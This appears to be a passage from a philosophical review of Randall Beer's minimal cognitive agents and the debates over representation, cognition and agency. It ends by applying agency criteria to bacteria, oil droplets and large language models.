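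R rose on average during evolution in both the Markov brains and the neural networks. Among the final Markov brains, those with higher R tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.55. For the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, not significantly different from zero. Marstaller and his colleagues suggest that neural networks of this type have more trouble forming memories. In both types, the internal states carried more information about the environment two steps earlier than about the present environment. This fits the task, in which the agent has to compare readings over time to tell which way a block is moving.

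R measures what an observer could learn from the internal states, but a representation must also be used as one by the agent. In Markov brains, R correlates with performance, which is indirect evidence of use. More evidence is desirable because, in Fitzpatrick's replication of Beer's agent, some of the units that tracked the object's width had little effect on behavior. R also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Marstaller and his colleagues include the motor outputs in M. In Woolford and Egbert's agent, the only candidate for an internal state is velocity, which can carry information about the hill that the sensor doesn't provide. If velocity is instead counted as an input, R must be zero.

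### Two descriptions of one agent

The choice of E is another difficulty. Marstaller and his colleagues described the environment by four yes-or-no features, such as whether the block was large and whether it was moving right, and acknowledged that this reflected their own view of what mattered. In *Making Room for Representation*, a commentary on Beer's circle and diamond study, Bullock (2003) had already warned that an agent's representations may correspond to things that play a role in its workings but that we leave out of our description of its world.

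Bullock accepted that Beer had explained his agent without representations, but asked whether Beer's method could have found any. A description of a computer as colliding atoms would not mention symbols, even if the computer were running a program full of them. If dynamical analysis is like this, its failure to find representations is not evidence that the agent lacks them. If it is instead neutral about representation, it should be able to identify representations in a system that has them, and could help decide which of the many rival notions of representation are useful. Bullock also thought a complete account should explain why the behavior looks meaningful, "why it is cognition rather than just motion".

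Beer and Williams (2015) partly met this challenge in *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents*. They evolved agents to compare the sizes of two objects that fall one after the other. The agent passively observes the first object, the cue, then has to catch or avoid the second, the probe, depending on whether it is larger or smaller than the cue. The cue is gone by the time the probe falls, so the agent must have kept some information about the cue's size.

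Beer and Williams first used information theory to calculate how much information each unit's state carried about the size of the cue at each moment. This showed which units still carried that information after the cue had gone. They then did the same for the relative size of cue and probe, which the agent needs for its decision. If there were four equally likely cue sizes and a unit ended the cue phase at a different level for each, it would carry two bits about the cue, but incomplete information about which object is larger, because that also depends on the probe.

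Their dynamical analysis followed the network's path through its possible states. Early in the probe's fall, the network heads towards a single attractor, whatever the cue's size. As the sensor input changes, so do the attractors, and at some point there are two, one leading to a catch and the other to avoidance. Paths that started from different remembered cue sizes then separate into two bundles. The information one unit carries about relative size peaks when the bundles are farthest apart.

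Beer and Williams regard the informational and dynamical descriptions of the network as complementary. Neither is a simplified version of the other, because the network follows a path in a single trial, while information is defined only across many trials. A unit at a level of 0.6 carries information about the cue only if its level would have been different with another cue. Information theory can therefore show where the network has kept information about the cue, and the dynamics show how that information affects the response.

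Together, the two analyses show an internal state that varies with an absent object and helps determine what the agent does about it, which is much of what a defender of representation could ask for. They don't show a symbol that the network looks up and compares with another, so someone who requires this of a representation can still say that the agent has none. But that person can no longer object that the dynamical approach avoids tasks where the relevant object is out of sight.

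Very small networks have since helped describe real animals. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. Networks with one to four units often predicted these choices better than standard models of learning, and the researchers could analyze them with the same dynamical tools. But these networks have no body. They predict each choice from a record of past choices and rewards, so their units must hold everything that carries over from one trial to the next, whereas a model agent can leave some of it in its position or speed.

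## Does so simple a system count as cognitive, or as an agent?

Beer does not claim that his agents are cognitive. In a 2020 note that Brancazio and Meyer discuss, he warned that "minimal cognition" had come to name a kind of thing rather than a research method. He added that it would be a mistake to think he had meant to model cognition itself. He modeled particular abilities that people take to be cognitive because he wanted ideas about those abilities to be testable.

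Beer doesn't think the mathematics settles the question. In a later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he argues that the mathematical concept of a dynamical system is not a scientific theory without further assumptions. He sketches a more specific framework that also draws on work about embodiment, animal nervous systems, artificial life and the biological roots of cognition.

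Beer used the word "agent" more freely. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes his 1995 definition, which requires an agent to have a body, pursue "internal or external goals" and keep interacting with its surroundings over a long period. The circle-catcher's goal comes from outside, which the definition allows, so it qualifies as an agent if a simulated body is enough.

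### Knowing that one is making a mistake

Beer wrote that the network alone does not "know" circles from diamonds. Clark asked about an agent that does know and still gets it wrong. He imagined a child playing the task as a video game who sometimes makes a move, knows at once that it is a mistake, and cannot correct it. Adults do the same when they read a "Do Not Flush" sign, understand it and flush anyway. In Beer's agent, the same few units both judge and act, so its behavior is the only evidence of what it has judged. Clark therefore found it odd to count a decision as made only when the agent can no longer reverse it. People often decide firmly and then change their minds, even without new information.

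A model agent can act in a way that no longer fits what it senses. In Fitzpatrick's replication, a late change in the object's shape did not affect the agent's response, although the object was in full view. But he found nothing in the network that treated the mismatch as an error.

Clark admitted that he might seem to be moving the goalposts, first to tasks that seem to need representations and now to mistakes that the agent itself can diagnose. He also suspected that the ability to diagnose one's own mistakes has much to do with language. If so, most animals would fail the test, which would make it a poor way to separate the cognitive from the noncognitive. The test is more useful as a challenge to Beer's way of explaining behavior, which puts neural, bodily and environmental variables on an equal footing. Clark doubted that this kind of explanation would still be enough for an agent whose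 judgments and habits can conflict.

In *Mind/body problems?*, De Pinedo and Noble argued that Beer had given up too much because, as they read him, he assumed that talk of knowledge and meaning must either reduce to internal representations or disappear. They proposed that knowledge and meaning belong to the agent and its environment together. As evidence, they cited Beer's own description of his agent as a circle-catcher. They argued that someone who had only the equations would find it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to see that the agent's activity served to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

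The pattern is easier to recover than De Pinedo and Noble suggest. Anyone who solved the equations for many starting positions would see that the horizontal distance ends near zero for one shape and far from zero for the other, but couldn't tell from the equations that these outcomes are successes. De Pinedo and Noble know that because they know what evolution selected the agent for. A useful description also doesn't establish that the system has a mind. Brancazio and Meyer make this point about chemistry, where researchers adopt words such as "memory" and "sensing" as a working assumption to help them investigate a system before they know whether it is cognitive.

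### Behavior or organization?

Barandiaran and Moreno, in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive* (2006), praised Beer's method as one of the best available but objected to selecting agents for their behavior alone. Van Gelder had set aside the question of what makes something cognitive to ask how cognitive agents work. Barandiaran and Moreno replied that nobody can fully explain how cognitive agents work without saying what makes them cognitive, because the same dynamics occur in chemical reactions and economies.

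Barandiaran and Moreno give the example of a dog called Coggy, who is usually friendly to his owner but barks at him one day because he smells different. A researcher could evolve a simulated robot to do the same by rewarding it for reacting differently whenever a familiar object has an unfamiliar smell. They deny that the robot would be the dog's cognitive equal. Coggy barks because the smell has upset his habitual way of recognizing his owner, while the robot only reproduces the reaction that the researcher rewarded.

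They suggest that cognition depends on a web of patterns in neural activity. Each pattern lasts only while the behavior it produces and the surrounding patterns support it. A cognitive system acts to preserve this web and forms new patterns when old ones break down. The circle-catcher does neither. Its activity changes during a trial, but its weights, biases and time constants stay fixed, so an agent that misses every circle begins the next trial with the same network.

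Barandiaran and Moreno conceded that nobody had studied brain dynamics on the scale needed to test this hypothesis. Their criterion also counts against Beer's project only if a model must be cognitive to teach us about cognition, and Barandiaran does not believe that it must. In *Animats in the Modeling Ecosystem* (2009), Barandiaran and Chemero defended Beer's agent against Barbara Webb, who builds robot crickets. Webb thought the agent's relevance to biology depended on how closely it matched real cognitive systems. Barandiaran and Chemero described it as a conceptual model, which researchers build to find out what a theory's assumptions imply.

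### Bacteria and oil droplets

Other writers require less of a cognitive system. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that all living systems are cognitive, because each must regulate its exchanges with its surroundings to keep itself going. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken objected in 2006 that this doesn't distinguish cognition from life. Brancazio and colleagues recount that van Duijn's group compared two things the bacterium *E. coli* does. When it has lactose but no glucose, its preferred sugar, a genetic switch lets it digest the lactose. The group regarded this as chemistry within the metabolism. The bacterium also swims in response to chemical gradients (chemotaxis), which changes what its metabolism has to work with. Chemotaxis requires coordinating sensing with movement, and van Duijn and his colleagues place the beginning of cognition there.

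The circle-catcher also coordinates sensing with movement, but it has no metabolism for that coordination to serve. Van Duijn and his colleagues require both for cognition. A critic could ask why metabolism should matter if coordination is what distinguishes swimming from digestion. Barandiaran and Moreno instead think the requirement is too weak. For them, steering that serves only metabolic needs is not yet cognitive, and cognition begins when a nervous system, or something equivalent, has its own organization to preserve.

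None of these criteria measures how much machinery a behavior takes. A bacterium's chemical detection network has an estimated 8,000 receptors, according to Brancazio and Meyer, and it compares chemical levels using two feedback cycles that run at different speeds. Beer's agent is far simpler, with seven sensors and 14 units. The bacterium passes van Duijn's test and the agent fails it.

Lyon (2020), in *Of what is "minimal cognition" the half-baked version?*, objects to the category. She argues that people who describe some living organisms' cognition as minimal imply that it is not fully fledged, but don't specify what the full version is. She thinks this kind of claim may be unique in the biological sciences, and prefers to speak just of cognition, as a function necessary for living. Her objection works well against terms such as "proto-cognition", which suggest a stage before cognition.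 It has less force against someone looking for the simplest complete case, since a single cell can be a minimal organism and still be a complete one.

McGivern (2020), in *Active materials*, questions the restriction to living things. Active materials are synthetic materials that propel themselves, such as an oil droplet in an alkaline solution. A chemical in the oil reacts with the water, which sets up a flow inside the droplet that moves it along. Such droplets can follow an acidity gradient, even through a maze by the shortest path.

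McGivern's argument rests on how minimal models work in physics. A grid with far fewer particles than a real fluid can explain how fluids flow, because the grid has the features that flow depends on and so is itself a case of flow. Likewise, droplets must be cases of cognition to have any value as minimal models of it in this sense. McGivern is prepared to accept the very inclusive concept of minimal cognition that this requires. The same argument could be made to anyone who calls Beer's agents minimal models of cognition.

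Brancazio and Meyer reply that this account of minimal models doesn't apply to cognitive behaviors, because they have no shared set of features like those of flow. They propose, for the sake of argument, that a behavior is cognitive if it links sensing to movement and serves the system's own survival. A slime mold avoids its own trails, which mark places it has already searched, but crosses them when it has nowhere new to go. Droplets also avoid their own chemical trails, but they don't adjust this avoidance to any need.

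The modeler Matthew Egbert points out that the reaction driving the droplet also moves it towards conditions that speed up the reaction. Brancazio and Meyer answer that this doesn't serve the droplet as a whole. But the system Egbert proposed as self-maintaining was the reaction together with the flow and movement it causes, so the disagreement is partly about which system to consider. Brancazio and Meyer's defense of Beer doesn't depend on settling this, because his agents can be counterexamples to a claim of necessity even if they aren't cognitive.

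### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues reviewed existing definitions of agency and found that they share the core idea of a system doing something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They drew three conditions from this idea and count a system as an agent only if it meets all three.

| Case | Distinct individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
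|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming by chemotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To be an individual, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing its own membrane. The three authors think that robots usually count as individuals only because their parts hold together and an observer finds it useful to treat them as one thing. The circle-catcher has even less of a boundary. It is a disc because Beer's program defines it as one, and it cannot wear out or fall apart.

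Barandiaran and his colleagues add that if every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This argument shows only that some agents must define themselves, because the regress stops at the first observer that defines itself.

Simulated things can come closer to meeting this condition. Beer has studied gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid of the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider continually re-forms itself, and a disturbance can destroy it. Brancazio and Meyer describe two initially identical gliders that went through different disturbances and then the same disturbance, which only one survived. Beer used gliders to test Maturana and Varela's ideas but didn't argue that they are alive.

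The second condition is that the system be the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the agent and E for that of the environment:

dS/dt = F(S, E),  dE/dt = G(S, E)

These equations treat the two sides alike. One side counts as an agent because it sometimes changes the conditions under which the two interact. For example, a diver standing on a cliff interacts with solid ground until she puts herself in free fall with a few muscle movements. The dive is her action even though gravity then causes nearly all of her motion.

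The circle-catcher probably meets this condition in a weak form, since only its motors change the horizontal distance to the object. This may not be enough on a strict reading, because the agent changes its position but never the rules that link position, sensing and movement. But Barandiaran and his colleagues also accept the ability to break off an interaction as an extreme case, and the agent does this if it moves far enough from a diamond that none of its rays touch it.

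Beer's agent fails the third condition, which requires that success and failure matter to the system itself. None of its sixteen equations contains a term for success. The agent runs the same way whether it is about to catch a diamond or avoid one, and only the experimenter's score distinguishes the two.

### Whose goal is it?

Barandiaran and Moreno reject the kind of argument by which the score would give the agent a goal, much as natural selection gave goals to animals. They write that selecting cars by color would not give the cars the purpose of pleasing their owners. The comparison is a little weak, because selection shaped the network that produces the evolved agent's behavior, whereas a car's color doesn't affect how it runs. Their other example, the thermostat, is closer because it uses feedback to correct the temperature, though someone else chose that temperature.

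Fitzpatrick rewarded his agent for telling circles from diamonds, but it distinguished them by width. When it caught a diamond that he had shrunk, it made a mistake if its goal concerned shape, but acted correctly if its goal concerned width. Nothing in the agent determines which goal it had, so whether it made a mistake depends on the outside observer. But a bacterium that swims into poison has gone wrong whatever an observer thinks, because the poison threatens the processes that keep it alive.

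The score can therefore count as the agent's goal under Beer's 1995 definition, and it helps explain why the agent has its particular network. It doesn't give the agent a norm of its own in the sense Barandiaran and his colleagues require. The learning agents that Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved come somewhat closer to having one, because they received a signal after a bad choice and changed their behavior. But the experimenters decided which choices were bad, and the food didn't sustain the agents.

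To close this gap, Barandiaran and Moreno suggested rewarding agents for keeping some internal quantity stable that would run down unless they behaved in the right way. Failure would then have consequences inside the simulation. A skeptic could say that the programmer had merely written those consequences in, and a defender could ask why it matters whether a programmer or chemistry supplied them. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still grounds agency in self-maintenance, from the first protocells to human beings, and holds that in agents goals replace equilibria. Beer, by contrast, starts his explanation of the circle-catcher from equilibria, the steady states of its network.

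### Language models

Few writers seem to have applied these criteria to current AI systems. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions from 2009 to large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents.

On individuality, they point out that people build and maintain a language model, and that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text in process, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware. On norms, they argue that engineers choose the measure of error that training reduces, and that the model does not risk breaking down if it fails. A language model partly meets the remaining condition. It needs a prompt to start, but each piece of text it produces becomes part of its next input, so its own output helps determine what it does next. Engineers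 strengthen this effect when they add external memory, planning, self-checking, tools or other models.

The circle-catcher fails the individuality and norms conditions for much the same reasons as a language model. Its designer set its boundary, and an external score shaped it. The two systems differ more in memory. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a language model as having no internal state beyond the text it feeds back to itself, which makes it resemble van Dartel's reactive agents, whose memory was in their surroundings. Beer's network carries its own activity from moment to moment, but this doesn't help it meet the norms condition.

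They treat a model's failure to notice its mistakes unless prompted as a sign that it lacks norms. That argument is weaker now, because models trained to reason step by step can check and correct their work before they answer. Such a model also comes closer than Beer's agent to separating acting from judging, as Clark asked, since it can write down an answer and then reject it. Their point about risk is unaffected, because the model's continued existence still doesn't depend on getting the answer right.

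Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models fairly easily qualify as agents on the computational view, which requires inference from representations but not self-maintenance. Under Beer's 1995 definition, a user or an engineer could set the system's goal, but a chatbot that waits for prompts would not qualify because it lacks a body and continuous, long-term interaction with its surroundings. A robot controlled by a language model could meet both requirements.
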